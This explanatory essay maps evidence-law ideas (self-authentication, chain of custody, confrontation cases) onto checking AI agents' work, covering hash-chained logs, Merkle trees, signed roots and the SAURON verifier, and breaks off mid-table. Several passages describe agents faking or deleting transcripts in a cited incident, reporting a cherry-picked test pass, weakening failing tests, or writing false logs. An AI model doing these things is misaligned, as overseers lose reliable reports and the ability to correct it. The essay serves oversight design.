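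An opponent can't force the last step just by objecting. According to Joseph, an adequate certification shifts the burden to the opponent to raise enough doubt about the exhibit. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* adds that speculation about tampering is no basis for an objection, since an opponent could say the same about any electronic file.

The article's first worked example is a civil case in Chicago over whether Susan Hall used her home computer to open files on a particular USB drive. Windows automatically records each connected drive in a database called the registry. A forensic technician near Boston has printed the entry, which gives the drive's make, model and serial number and the time of its last connection. Under the old practice, the technician would have had to travel to Chicago to explain how the registry works and how the printout was made. Under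 Rule 902(13), the technician can explain this in a written certification, and if Hall doesn't dispute it, no witness has to authenticate the printout. The printout still doesn't show who plugged in the drive or whether anyone opened the files.

In a later example, a technician named Smith copies the phone of a suspect in a San Diego bank robbery and confirms that the copy is identical by comparing hashes, short strings computed from the data. Smith sends the copy to Jones in Atlanta, who finds text messages to an alleged accomplice, including a question about whether "Taurus the Bull" is out of the shop. The robbers had driven away in a Ford Taurus. Without Rule 902(14), the government needs Smith to testify about the copying and Jones to testify about the search. Under the rule, Smith can certify the copy, and only Jones has to testify, because he has findings to explain.

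A little arithmetic shows when certification is worthwhile. Suppose a technician needs two hours to write a certification, or 16 hours to travel and testify. If opponents dispute a share *d* of certified exhibits, and every dispute requires testimony, the average cost per exhibit is

> 2 + 16·d hours

The average is below 16 hours as long as opponents dispute fewer than 87.5 percent of the exhibits. If they dispute 5 percent, it is 2.8 hours. These numbers are invented, but the saving would be large under most plausible ones. Safety depends on whether opponents dispute most of the bad exhibits.

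The procedure can also narrow a dispute. In another of the article's examples, a woman named Moreno claims serious leg injuries, and the defendant has a photograph of her dancing a few weeks after the accident. It came from her ex-husband's phone, and Moreno says he pasted her into it. She may not dispute how the technician copied the file from the phone. The defendant can then use a certificate for that step, and both sides can focus on whether the ex-husband edited the picture.

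States have continued to copy the federal approach. In January 2026, the Arkansas Supreme Court's *In re Amendments to Rule 902 of the Arkansas Rules of Evidence* (2026) aligned the state's rule with the federal one, covering electronic records in particular. The change took effect immediately.

### Proof of origin only

A certification under either of the new categories shows where something came from. In an example from U.S. Courts, a spreadsheet's certificate establishes only that the output came from the computer, and the opponent can still argue that the figures are unreliable. Likewise, if a plaintiff in a defamation case certifies a printout of a web page, the defendant can still deny having posted the offending statement.

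Rule 902(13) applies only to a process that "produces an accurate result", so the certifier must address accuracy. But the certifier has to support that claim only to the low standard for authentication. A judge who accepts the certificate has not decided that the process is accurate, and the opponent can contest its accuracy separately.

*United States v. Browne* shows how much a certificate can leave out. At the defendant's trial for sexual offences against minors, the prosecution offered five Facebook chat logs, four of them involving an account named "Billy Button". Facebook's records custodian certified that the company's automated systems had made and kept the logs in the ordinary course of business. The prosecution argued that the certificate made each entire log self-authenticating as a business record.

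The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed. Judge Krause (2016) wrote for the court in *USA v. Tony Browne* that the chats mattered only if Browne and the victims had written them, but the custodian could say only that messages had passed between certain accounts at certain times. The usual reasons for trusting business records also do not apply to the messages, because Facebook does not check what its users write or rely on it in running its business. Krause compared the certificate to a postal receipt, which is no evidence that the letter inside is accurate.

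Browne still lost his appeal, because the prosecution had plenty of other evidence that he was the author. He had admitted that the account was his, several victims had met him after arranging it by message, and federal agents had recovered photographs of victims from a phone they seized at his home. CA3blog's *New opinion — Third Circuit clarifies authentication of social media content* notes an apparent split with the Fourth Circuit over whether the certificate makes Facebook pages self-authenticating.

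Rule 902(13) came into force the year after *Browne* and would not have changed the result. As *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* explains, someone at Facebook could now certify that its system accurately records the text of chats. The certification would cover the words as well as the times and accounts, but the prosecution would still need evidence of who typed the messages.

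### Certificates in criminal trials

The Sixth Amendment gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, which limits what the prosecution can prove with a signed document. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the prosecution had offered certificates in which laboratory analysts swore that a substance was cocaine of a certain weight. The Supreme Court held that the defendant was entitled to confront the analysts. The certificates contained exactly the testimony the analysts would have given in court, and their only purpose under state law was to serve as evidence of the substance's identity and weight.

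A certificate that only authenticates an existing record is different. The justices said they were not requiring everyone who could help authenticate a sample to appear in person. Lower courts have followed this distinction. In *United States v. Albino-Loe*, an appeals court accepted certificates attached to papers from the defendant's immigration file because the certificates authenticated the papers and contained no statement that the defendant was a foreigner. At the May 2026 meeting of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, its reporter said every federal circuit had rejected confrontation challenges to certificates under Rule 902(11).

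A single laboratory report can include both evidence that can be certified and evidence that requires a witness. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* gives the example of a test for heroin on a gas chromatograph, a machine that separates a sample into its chemical components. The prosecution can certify the machine's printout, because a machine is not a witness. But the chemist has to testify if the prosecution wants to use their opinion that the sample contained heroin, because it can't present that opinion by affidavit.

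The justices in *Melendez-Diaz* also indicated that a defendant could insist on confronting a clerk who certified that a search had turned up no record. Prosecutors had used such certificates to show, for instance, that a driver had no licence. The clerk is reporting a search and a conclusion drawn from it, rather than vouching for a document, so a defendant may reasonably want to ask how thorough the search was.

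*Smith v. Arizona* (2024) deals with a way around *Melendez-Diaz*. If the analyst who ran a drug test is unavailable, the prosecution might call a second expert to explain the report. The Supreme Court held that the second expert may not pass the absent analyst's testimonial statements on to the jury, even if the prosecution says they only show the basis for the expert's own opinion. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, lower courts disagree about whether the expert may rely on such a report without telling the jury what it says, though most seem to think not. The committee has postponed any change to the rule on expert testimony because it expects the Supreme Court to settle the question.

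These cases draw a useful distinction between saying where a record came from and saying what it means, although they concern the rights of people accused of crimes and don't restrict certificates in civil trials or determine what an overseer should believe. *Smith* adds that a statement about what a record means gains little when someone who didn't do the work repeats it. If one model summarizes another's findings without redoing any of the analysis, the overseer still has only one analysis.

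### Adding a category: tribal records

Category 1 covers the sealed documents of the United States, the states, their towns and counties, and the former Panama Canal Zone, but not those of Native American tribes. In 2024, a federal judge in Oklahoma suggested adding federally recognized tribes, and the Department of Justice later formally proposed the change. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in favour in May 2026. The Judicial Conference of the United States published the amendment for comment that August, on the same timetable as the changes to Rule 104, so it cannot take effect before December 2028. A public hearing is set for 11 January 2027 if anyone asks to testify.

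The issue matters most in prosecutions for crimes on tribal land, where the government may have to prove that the defendant or the victim is an Indian in the legal sense. Prosecutors now often do this with a tribal record and a custodian's certificate under Rule 902(11), and in some recent cases they failed to meet the rule's requirements. Under the amendment, the tribe's seal and signature would be enough to authenticate the record, but the record would still have to fall within a hearsay exception.

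Supporters argue that tribes are governments and deserve the same treatment as the others on the list. They also want to spare tribal officials long journeys to court. Five states have already made this change to their own rules. The committee asked 578 tribes and nations for comment, and only eight replied, all in favour. A tribe that disliked the change could also decline to seal its records.

The Federal Public Defender on the committee cast the only vote against the change. Jami Johnson, a public defender in Arizona and a citizen of the Choctaw Nation, told the committee that it would make tribal records hard to challenge. The Navajo and Cherokee nations, for example, release no information about a member without that person's consent, and the federal Freedom of Information Act does not apply to tribes. Defence lawyers now typically receive the custodian's certificate about a week before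 trial, so they can interview the custodian and, if they have real doubts, call the custodian as a witness. If the record came with only a seal, they might not know whom to ask.

Johnson's objection is stronger than the lopsided vote suggests. The supporters argued mainly from equal treatment and convenience, and nobody at the meeting offered evidence on how often tribal records are wrong or forged. The Interior Department publishes a list of recognized tribes, which lets a judge confirm that the tribe named on a seal exists but does not help a defence lawyer check whether the entry about the defendant is correct. When opponents have no way to investigate a record, their failure to object is very little evidence that it is sound. The same difficulty probably affects some state and federal records, so it may be a better argument for giving defendants access to the underlying file than for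 excluding tribal records from self-authentication.

### Could a model's output authenticate itself?

In court, a party can already try to use Rule 902(13) to authenticate an AI system's output. An overseer outside court can also use the reasoning behind Rule 902, but some of the reasons apply there much better than others. The legal sources deal with trials, so what follows is analysis.

Of the reasons courts accept self-authenticating documents, a document's appearance is the least useful for verifying AI claims. A model can produce a convincing letterhead, newspaper page or test log in seconds, so an overseer should not trust an agent's report any more because it looks official. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules warns in its notes to draft Rule 901(c), which covers deepfakes, that the danger extends to many items in Rule 902, "most obviously newspapers and publications".

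A digital signature is a good replacement for the seal. A program uses the signer's secret key, a long number, to mark a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check the mark. The government's electronic copy of the Federal Rules of Evidence has a digital signature, with an attestation that nobody has altered the file since the Government Publishing Office released it. The test program in the coding example could sign its output too. This works only if the agent cannot use the key, because otherwise it could sign a false log.

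The overseer also needs to know whose key it is. A public list of keys and the systems they belong to would serve the same purpose as the Interior Department's list of tribes. Like that list, it would identify the source of a record without showing that the record was correct.

Nobody can prosecute a model for perjury, so the threat of punishment has to fall on a person or company. A deployer, meaning the business that puts the model to work, can promise in a contract that its logs are complete and pay damages if they are not. But unlike a bank whose customers are suing each other, it has an interest in making its model look dependable. Its most trustworthy records are probably those it needs for its own purposes, such as the times, account names and quantities of text it uses for billing. *Browne* suggests that a deployer can vouch for which model sent a text, to which account and when,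 but that this is no reason to believe the text.

Self-authentication suits some of the coding agent's four sentences better than others. An engineer could certify the log behind the claim that 412 tests passed, much as the technician certified the registry entry. The library's manual resembles an official publication, and the overseer can compare the agent's quotation with the publisher's copy. The claim that the routine is correct for every valid date is more like the chemist's opinion about the heroin, and a certificate of origin does not support it. "I found no other problems" is close to the clerk's report of a search that found nothing, so the overseer needs to know where the agent looked.

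Someone still has to sign the certificate, and who should sign depends on what it covers. The model is a poor candidate because its signature would only add another statement from the source the overseer is trying to check. The employee who gave the agent its task can say what the instructions were and which file came back, but may know nothing about how the system works. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has the same worry about witnesses who merely "pressed the button".

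An engineer who runs the deployer's logging system is better placed to certify origin. To do so honestly, the engineer would need to know:

- which version of the model ran, and with what standing instructions and tools;
- that the system records every output and tool result automatically;
- that neither the agent nor its user could edit or delete those records;
- that the exported file matches the stored one.

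Few people could certify that the model "produces an accurate result". A technician can vouch for the process that creates Windows registry entries because Windows makes the same kind of entry each time someone plugs in a drive, but a language model may be accurate on one kind of question and poor on the next. The signer would need test results, including error rates, for the same version of the model on similar work. In the notes to draft Rule 707, on AI output offered without an expert, the committee also asks whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested the system. One person is unlikely to know all this, but several people could each certify the part they know, as with foreign public documents. The developer could vouch for the model version, an outside tester for its error rate and the deployer's engineer for the logs.

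An overseer can usually spread the time spent on a certificate over far more items than a court can. If an engineer takes three hours to inspect the logging system, and the inspection covers one day's 4,000 claims, that is 2.7 seconds per claim. The time per claim falls further if the system stays the same for a month. But a single mistake in the inspection affects every record the certificate covers. The certificate also stops being good evidence when someone changes the logging system or gives the agent new permissions, so the engineer should state which configuration it covers and sign a new certificate after any such change.

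## Chain of custody and tamper-evident records of what an AI did

An engineer who certifies an agent's log has to vouch that nobody changed it between the run and the review. Police officers have to show much the same about seized drugs, and they do it with a chain of custody, a record of who held an item and what each person did with it from collection to trial. Designers of logging systems for AI agents pursue the same goal with cryptography. Judges in drug cases already argue about some of the hardest problems these designers face.

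### Which items need a custody record

An officer who wrote down a pistol's serial number can identify the pistol in court a year later, and officers can scratch their initials on an object that has no number, as the treatise chapter *Real Evidence* notes. But no witness can tell one gram of cocaine from another by sight. Lawyers call such items fungible, and swapping one for another would leave no visible sign.

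The UNC School of Government's guide *Real Evidence* gives North Carolina's rule on chain of custody. A party needs a detailed chain only if the item is hard to identify, or if it is easy to alter and there is reason to think somebody altered it. Custody also matters when a case depends on a laboratory result. The officer's initials connect the bag in court to the arrest, but the prosecution must also connect the bag to the sample the laboratory tested. *Real Evidence* warns that without that link, the result may not be relevant.

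Courts don't require certainty that nobody tampered with the evidence. In *United States v. Gardi*, a military court required continuous custody for marijuana and said the government could not rely solely on a presumption that officers handle evidence properly. But the government did not have to rule out every possibility of tampering. In *United States v. Gonzales*, another military case, the court applied the usual test to a urine sample, which requires the judge to be satisfied that "in reasonable probability" nobody had changed it in important respects.

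The Fourth Circuit's *U.S. v. Howard-Arias* (1982) describes the custody rule as a variation on ordinary authentication. The Coast Guard salvaged about 240 bales of marijuana from a sinking trawler. The officer who seized them, the custodian and the chemist all testified, but the agent who took the marijuana from the Coast Guard to the Drug Enforcement Administration in Norfolk did not. The judges asked whether it was improbable that someone had exchanged the marijuana or tampered with it, and they accepted the gap in testimony.

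An agent's text log is fungible evidence, much as cocaine is. A line reading "412 passed" looks the same whether a test program printed it or the agent typed it, and anyone who can write to the file can change the number.

### When a gap matters

A gap in custody usually affects how much weight the jury gives an exhibit, not whether the exhibit is admissible. The Supreme Court endorsed this approach in a footnote to *Melendez-Diaz*. It left the prosecution to decide which steps in the chain are important enough to prove, but any testimony the prosecution offers must be live if the defendant objects. Treating gaps as a question of weight fits the low standard for authentication, which leaves the closer judgement to the jury.

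The New York Court of Appeals' *People v Baez* (2024) shows how far judges will go. During a traffic stop, a bag fell from Melvin Baez's jacket and he stamped on it. Officer Lin testified that the bag tore, so she tied it inside a latex glove and put the glove in an evidence envelope, which she left on a desk at the station. Officer Lewis collected the envelope early the next morning. He photographed the contents, weighed everything together at nine grams on an uncalibrated scale, and sealed it in a numbered package. The laboratory received the package intact and found 5.535 grams of cocaine, but the analyst saw no tear in the bag.

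The majority upheld the conviction. The gap had lasted a few hours at most, the envelope was in a police station, and Lewis found it where Lin said it would be. The analyst had weighed only the powder in the larger bag, which explained the difference in weight, and might have missed the tear. Judge Rivera, dissenting, replied that the analyst had looked at the bag again in court and confirmed that it had no holes. Rivera would also have required clear and convincing evidence of custody, whereas the majority asked only whether there was enough evidence for a factfinder to conclude that the drugs were the ones seized.

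The dissent has the better argument about the torn bag. The seals and matching numbers were good evidence that the laboratory received what Lewis had packed, but not that Lewis had packed what Lin picked up off the ground. Tamper-evident logs have the same limitation.

Two years later, the same judges of the New York Court of Appeals decided *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)* (2026), a child-protection case that rested on three video clips of apparent abuse. A man under investigation for other crimes told an FBI agent that he had hacked the family's security camera in 2019 and saved some of what he saw. The FBI recovered the clips about two and a half years later. The man never testified, and nobody knew how he had chosen the clips or what he had left out. A lower court had treated these doubts as a question of how much weight to give the clips, but the majority held that the clips were inadmissible.

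An investigator had confirmed that the living room in the clips matched the real one. The majority gave this little weight, because a fabricated video can use real footage of a real room. Judge Troutman, dissenting, objected that nobody at trial had mentioned deepfakes or offered evidence of fabrication, and warned that the decision would leave abused children unprotected. But the decision is consistent with *Baez*, where the gap in custody was one night while the police held the evidence. In *M.S.*, an unsworn stranger with criminal charges to worry about had held the only copy for years and selected its contents.

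New York now gives jurors some of the same guidance. Under the model instruction in New York Courts' *Chain of Custody*, they may consider how long any gap lasted and whether inconsistencies have a logical explanation. An overseer whose logs have gaps needs somebody to weigh the same factors, because a program that only checks whether a log file is present will treat the *Baez* gap and the *M.S.* gap alike.

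### Why looking at the exhibit is not enough

Custody records would matter less if people could spot a fake by inspecting it. In a study summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), Wang, Cerrone and Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages as authentic or AI-generated. The participants did slightly but significantly worse than chance. They scored at chance on images and audio, where they tended to accept fakes, and below chance on video and text, where they tended to reject genuine items.

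Legal training gave no advantage. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, and participants were most confident about the type of item they judged least accurately. The exact scores must depend on which fakes the researchers chose, and jurors at a trial would also hear where an exhibit came from. Still, the study is good evidence that judges and jurors shouldn't rely on their own eyes to spot fakes.

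Cheng (2026), in *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence*, is less worried about fakes. He argues that people start with a base rate of trust in each kind of evidence, which depends on how common forgery is. They trust banknotes because few are counterfeit, and they question witnesses because witnesses often lie. He argues that if deepfakes become common, jurors will trust video less, and the existing rules will be adequate.

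Cheng points out that courts were wary of photographs at first and treated them as illustrations of testimony, so a witness had to vouch that the picture matched what they had seen. Surveillance cameras made this impractical, because often nobody had seen the event. Courts developed the "silent witness" theory, which admits a recording if there is evidence that the process that produced it was reliable. Cheng expects that easily made fakes could lead courts to require a vouching witness again, unless technology such as cryptographic marks added by the camera preserves some trust in the images themselves.

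Cheng is probably right that people will become more suspicious, but suspicion alone doesn't help them tell real from fake. Bayes' rule makes this clear:

> odds that an item is genuine, after a check = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a check is the share of genuine exhibits that pass it divided by the share of fakes that pass. If half of all exhibits are fake and jurors spot fakes no better than chance, the ratio is about 1, so an exhibit that looks real to them still has a 50 percent chance of being genuine. A check that passes 99 percent of genuine exhibits and 1 percent of fakes has a ratio of 99 and raises that chance to 99 percent. Jurors who become more suspicious lower the starting odds for every exhibit, including genuine ones.

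Wang and colleagues want a new rule for this reason. Once an opponent gives a specific basis for suspecting AI fabrication, the proponent would have to prove authenticity by a preponderance of the evidence, and courts would routinely look into provenance and custody. Cheng sees no need for special rules, but he also thinks that trust will have to come from an item's source. Overseers likewise have to base their trust in an agent's log on the process that recorded it, as courts do with evidence admitted under the silent witness theory.

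### How hashes make a log tamper-evident

Hashes, which let a technician confirm a phone copy under Rule 902(14), can also protect an agent's log. SHA-256, the hash function in most of the systems below, produces a 32-byte hash from an input of any length. The same input always gives the same hash, while changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A hash can therefore identify a file the way a serial number identifies a fungible item, but unlike the number on an evidence bag, it changes if the contents change.

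A hash check can be too strict. If one program writes the time as "9:00" and another as "09:00", the hashes differ although the meaning is the same. Logging systems avoid such false alarms by converting each record to a standard form before hashing it. A mismatch shows that some byte changed, but a person may still have to find out whether the change matters, as the judges did with the bag in *Baez*.

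To protect the order of events, a logger can chain its entries. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for enforcing signed limits on what agents may do, includes the previous entry's hash in the calculation of each new one:

> hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here *rᵢ* is the new record, *hᵢ₋₁* is the hash of the entry before it, *H* is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". Suppose the coding agent edits the date routine, runs the tests, gets three failures, edits again and gets 412 passes. If someone later deletes the failed run, every hash after it changes, so anyone who wrote down the final hash beforehand will notice.

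A chain is slow to check, though. An overseer who wants to confirm one entry has to recompute every hash from that entry to the end. A Merkle tree, which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle described in the 1980s, solves this by combining hashes in pairs. For eight entries, it works as follows:

1. The logger hashes each entry, giving eight hashes.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, giving four.
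3. It repeats this to get two hashes and then one, called the root.
4. It publishes the root somewhere it cannot later change.
5. To prove that entry 3 belongs, it supplies the entry with three hashes: that of entry 4, that of the pair 1–2, and that of the group 5–8.
6. The overseer hashes entry 3, joins the result with each supplied hash in turn, and checks that the final result equals the published root.

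Anyone substituting a false entry 3 would have to find other data that lead to the same root, which is infeasible. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 (2^20) events needs a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each, while the log itself would take up about 537 megabytes at 512 bytes per event. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports a proof of 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, for a log of 10,000 entries in a working system, which matches the predicted size.

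Zhang's system also produces consistency proofs, which show that an earlier version of the log is the beginning of a later one. An overseer who saved Monday's root can use one on Friday to confirm that the agent's operator has only added entries since.

### Publishing, dating and signing the root

The log reveals tampering only if its root hash is protected. Someone who controls both the log and the only copy of its root can rewrite an entry, recompute the hashes and present a log that passes every test. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) describes the standard solution, which is to keep just the root hash in a trusted place, so the large log can stay on an ordinary, less trusted machine.

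*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compares several trusted places to store roots. A company that only wants to audit itself can use write-once storage. Two companies that already agree on an auditor can send roots to a public transparency log or a timestamping service. The paper recommends a public blockchain for parties that never agreed on a neutral third party, because either side can read the root there without trusting the other. An overseer checking its own coding agent has little need for a blockchain.

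How often the logger publishes a root also matters, because an intruder can rewrite anything recorded since the last one. If the agent performs 100 actions every ten minutes and the logger publishes after every 100 actions, the intruder can rewrite at most ten minutes of history.

A digital signature on the root shows whose key approved it, and a trusted timestamp shows when it existed. To get a timestamp, the logger sends the hash, but not the log, to an independent service, which adds the time and signs the result. *Mandato* proposes using providers that qualify under eIDAS, the European Union's regulation on electronic identification and trust services. According to *Mandato*, the timestamped roots would then carry a legal presumption of integrity. Anyone disputing the record would have to give a reason to doubt it, much as with self-authentication.

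Brömme (2026) stresses in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* that a timestamp shows only that a record existed by a certain time, not when the recorded event happened or what caused it. If an agent runs the tests at noon and the logger gets its timestamp at one o'clock, someone could have changed the output during that hour.

Hardware attestation helps establish which program produced the log. A special processor hashes the recording software as it loads and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. The overseer compares this hash with the approved software's hash. If they match, the approved recorder was running, although it may still have bugs. Zhang plans to add this protection because a user with full control of the machine could currently stop the recorder and rebuild its log.

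Cameras and image generators can attach content credentials to the files they produce, under a standard called C2PA, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The credentials are a signed statement of the file's origin and edits, including a hash of its content. Software checks that the hash matches the content, then that the signer's certificate leads back to a trusted authority (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026, *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*).

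Taking a screenshot of a picture removes its content credentials, and uploading it to a social network may do the same. Missing credentials are therefore weak evidence of fakery, since most genuine pictures in circulation will have lost theirs or never had any. An overseer is in a stronger position than a court because it controls the agent's tools and can require credentials for every file from the start. A missing credential would then be a real warning.

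### What these records cost

Keeping tamper-evident records adds little delay, storage or expense. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a typical delay of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes of storage per event. Publishing roots on a low-cost blockchain after every 100 events cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. For an agent that performs 4,000 actions a day, that comes to about 0.2 seconds of delay, two megabytes of storage and nine cents a day.

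Other proposals report similar figures. In tests of *AuditWeave* (2026), recording an event with hash chaining took 22.42 microseconds, against 0.24 for adding it to an ordinary list. That is about 93 times slower, but still short compared with a single call to a model, which typically takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Zhang's system needs up to 1.3 milliseconds per action because it also checks permissions and budgets. At 4,000 actions a day, this adds about five seconds.

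Bindschaedler and colleagues also report that their system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and fork (showing different people different versions of the log) in their tests, with no false alarms. Hash functions practically guarantee this result if the programmers make no mistakes, so the tests are evidence that the code works. They don't measure how often a real intruder would find a way around the recorder.

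More surprisingly, the system also makes records easier to search. Each event has separate fields for the action the model proposed, the rules that software checked, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects, so investigators can search by field. When Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for decisions by safety rules, every result of a field search was relevant, compared with about one in 77 for a plain text search. For tasks that one agent delegated to another, about one in 13 text search results was relevant. An overseer could get this benefit from well-organized records without any cryptography, and it may well be more useful than the tamper evidence.

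Keeping the records usable takes the most effort. A published root is no help if the operator has deleted the entries behind it, so somebody must store the entries, and the parties must agree on who may see them. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an operator can show an auditor three of 1,000 events and keep the rest encrypted. Software must also save a record before relying on it. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) examines the moment when a logging system confirms that it has stored a decision. If the system confirms before the decision is safely stored and then crashes, the agent may have acted on a decision that left no record.

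### False entries and missing ones

A hash protects whatever the recorder received, including false statements. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their system cannot guarantee that new entries are true once an intruder controls the computer. It protects only the entries made before the break-in. In the most worrying case, described by Brömme, a compromised logger hides the real message and publishes the hash of a harmless substitute.

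The risk is greatest when the agent writes its own log. Brömme cites a serious incident from 2026, in which OpenAI's models got around their restrictions during internal security tests. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, found that agents had tried to fake, edit or delete transcripts, and had limited success in faking records of tool use. Publishing hashes promptly would have made later edits easy to detect, but it would not have exposed a record that was false from the start.

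The recorder should therefore run outside the agent's control and take its data directly from the tools. When the test program finishes, it should send its output to the recorder and the agent at the same time. If the recorder gets the output from the agent instead, the overseer again has to trust the agent's report, even though the record is signed.

Omission is harder to deal with. If entries are numbered, an auditor can tell that number 57 was removed, but an action that the recorder never captured has no number. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, while *Mandato* says that an auditor can verify it. But the hashes alone can establish only that no recorded entry has disappeared.

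Zhang offers the stronger of two partial solutions, which is to make the recorder the only route to the agent's tools, so that the agent can change a file only through the recorder. This covers only actions that go through the recorder. If an agent found another way onto the network, the log would omit what it did there and still look complete.

The other solution is to decide in advance which records should exist. *A2A-CaseVerify* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) applies this to an insurance claim handled by several agents. The file must contain a doctor's opening of the case, an order for a test, a laboratory result and the claim, in that order, each linked to the next. If the result is missing, the paper's program rejects the claim even if every remaining record is genuine and unaltered. In tests, it rejected all 13 faulty files and accepted the two sound ones. The trial was small, and the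 method suits routine work much better than open-ended coding, where nobody knows beforehand what steps the agent will take.

If someone steals a signing key, software will accept the thief's records as authentic. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva put this at the top of their scale of threats and assume an attacker could do it for less than $50,000. Published roots limit the damage, because someone who steals a key in June cannot insert an entry into the March log without changing the March root, which other people already have. The thief can still forge new records until the owner discovers the theft and cancels the key. Brömme suggests requiring several people's keys for each signature, so that stealing one is not enough.

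### The record behind "all 412 tests pass"

The coding agent's claim about its tests shows how much of this an overseer actually needs. A useful signed record would contain:

- the hash of the program's code at the moment of the run;
- the hash of the test files and their settings;
- the command that started the tests, and the version of the test program;
- the full output, including skipped tests;
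- a run number and a timestamp.

The test program's account should sign the record of each test run with a key the agent cannot use. The overseer can then compare the code hash in that record with a hash of the code the agent delivered. If they match, these tests ran on this code and nobody has changed the output since. An agent that edited the code after its last successful run would produce a mismatch.

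The run number protects against selective reporting. Suppose one test fails at random half the time because of a timing fault. An agent that runs the suite five times has a 97 percent chance of seeing at least one clean pass, and it can report that run with a genuine record. The clips in *M.S.* posed a similar problem, partly because somebody had left material out. If the recorder numbers every run, the overseer can see that the reported pass was run 5 and ask for runs 1 to 4.

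The record doesn't show whether the agent weakened the tests. If the overseer kept a hash of the test files from before the agent started, comparing it with a new one can show that the files changed. But agents often have good reasons to edit tests, for example after renaming a function, and a hash cannot distinguish this from deleting the three tests that used to fail. Someone has to read the changes or run the old tests on the new code. If the hashes match, the overseer can skip that work, although the original tests may have been poor.

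For this claim, the overseer may not need a custody record. If the tests take four minutes, rerunning them on a clean machine is simpler than maintaining keys and timestamps, and it doesn't require trusting the recorder. Tamper-evident logs are more useful for things that nobody can reproduce, such as a manager's approval, an email to a customer, or the state of a database just before the agent deleted it.

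## Checking an agent's report against the record of its work

A tamper-evident trace is useful only if someone compares the agent's report with it. In court, *Rule 1006. Summaries to Prove Content* allows a party to offer a summary of records too voluminous to examine there, as long as the other parties can inspect the originals. An agent's report is likewise a summary of its trace, and an overseer can compare the two.

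Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, describe SAURON, a system that makes this comparison automatically. In their running example, a user asks an AI assistant to track February spending and update a report on savings for a house. The agent replies only that it has updated the report. The trace behind that reply has 51 events, and SAURON has to grade the work against a rubric, a list of 30 criteria written for the task. Three of them are:

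- The stored savings goal is $20,000.
- The Amazon total in the saved report matches the account data.
- The agent consulted the Chase account before reporting the total.

SAURON can check the savings goal from the final state, the files and data as the agent left them. The order of events appears only in the trace. Checking the Amazon total requires both the final state and the trace. The saved report lists $1,147, but the account data the agent retrieved show $1,832.48, so the report is $685.48 too low. Someone who read only the report would have no reason to doubt the figure.

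### From a claim to a receipt

SAURON's unit of evidence, which Sanayei and colleagues call an evidence atom, consists of a claim, an evidence type and a locator, which is the location of the support. For the savings goal, the claim is that the stored goal is $20,000, the type is a match with a stored value, and the locator is the path `budget.house_fund.goal`. SAURON has twelve evidence types, shown here with invented examples for the coding agent.

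| Evidence type | Example |
|---|---|
| Tool call present | The agent ran the test program |
| Tool call absent | The agent never used the email tool |
| Tool argument | The agent ran the tests with the full-suite option |
| Order of events | The last test run came after the last edit |
| Content of a trace event | The test output shows 412 passes |
| Content of the final response | The agent reported finding no other problems |
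| Value in the final state | The default time zone is set to UTC |
| Change in the final state | The recorded edit is present in the delivered code |
| Disagreement between sources | The agent reported creating a file that does not exist |
| Value in a file | The results file lists three skipped tests |
| Structure of a file | The results file is a spreadsheet |
| Missing required action | The agent never ran the tests the user asked for |

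The process works as follows:

1. A small model groups criteria that probably depend on the same evidence. It also writes a short guide to the task, which does not count as evidence.
2. For each group, a model called the investigator searches the state and trace with bounded queries, which return only a limited amount of text. A broad query might find the events that mention Amazon, and a targeted one then reads the amount.
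3. The investigator submits a claim with its type and locator.
4. Software retrieves the cited content. If it can't, it rejects the claim and gives the investigator the reason. In the example, this happens to a claim that the agent emailed the report.
5. Software checks exact claims mechanically. It can confirm that a tool call occurred, that one event came before another, that a stored value equals the claimed one, or that a file exists.
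6. Interpretive claims go to a "faithfulness checker", a separate model call that sees only the claim and the cited content. For instance, it might decide whether a passage really blames the month's overspending on one-off Amazon purchases.
7. The investigator proposes a verdict of "met" or "unmet". SAURON accepts it only if verified claims support it.
8. SAURON saves a receipt linking the verdict to those claims and their locations.

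The receipt for the Amazon criterion lowers *r*, the cost of a review, because a person can confirm the verdict by looking up two numbers.

SAURON does not accept a search with no matches as proof that something did not happen, because the investigator may have searched for the wrong word or seen only part of the record. To establish that the agent never used a tool, software checks every recorded tool call. If a criterion covers "all" or "every" item in a set, the evidence must cover the whole set, so the coding agent's claim about every valid date would fail.

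### What F1 measures, and the main result

Sanayei and colleagues tested SAURON on 100 simulated personal-assistant tasks with 2,586 criteria that people had already graded. About 770 of the criteria were unmet. A verifier that passed everything would therefore be right 70 percent of the time without catching a single failure. To avoid rewarding this, the team used F1, which combines precision (the share of reported failures that are real) and recall (the share of real failures that the verifier reports):

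> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, SAURON caught about 749 failures, missed 21 and raised 44 false alarms. Its precision was 94 percent and its recall 97 percent, for an F1 of 0.96, compared with zero for the verifier that passes everything.

| Verifier | What it could inspect | Missed failures | False alarms | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
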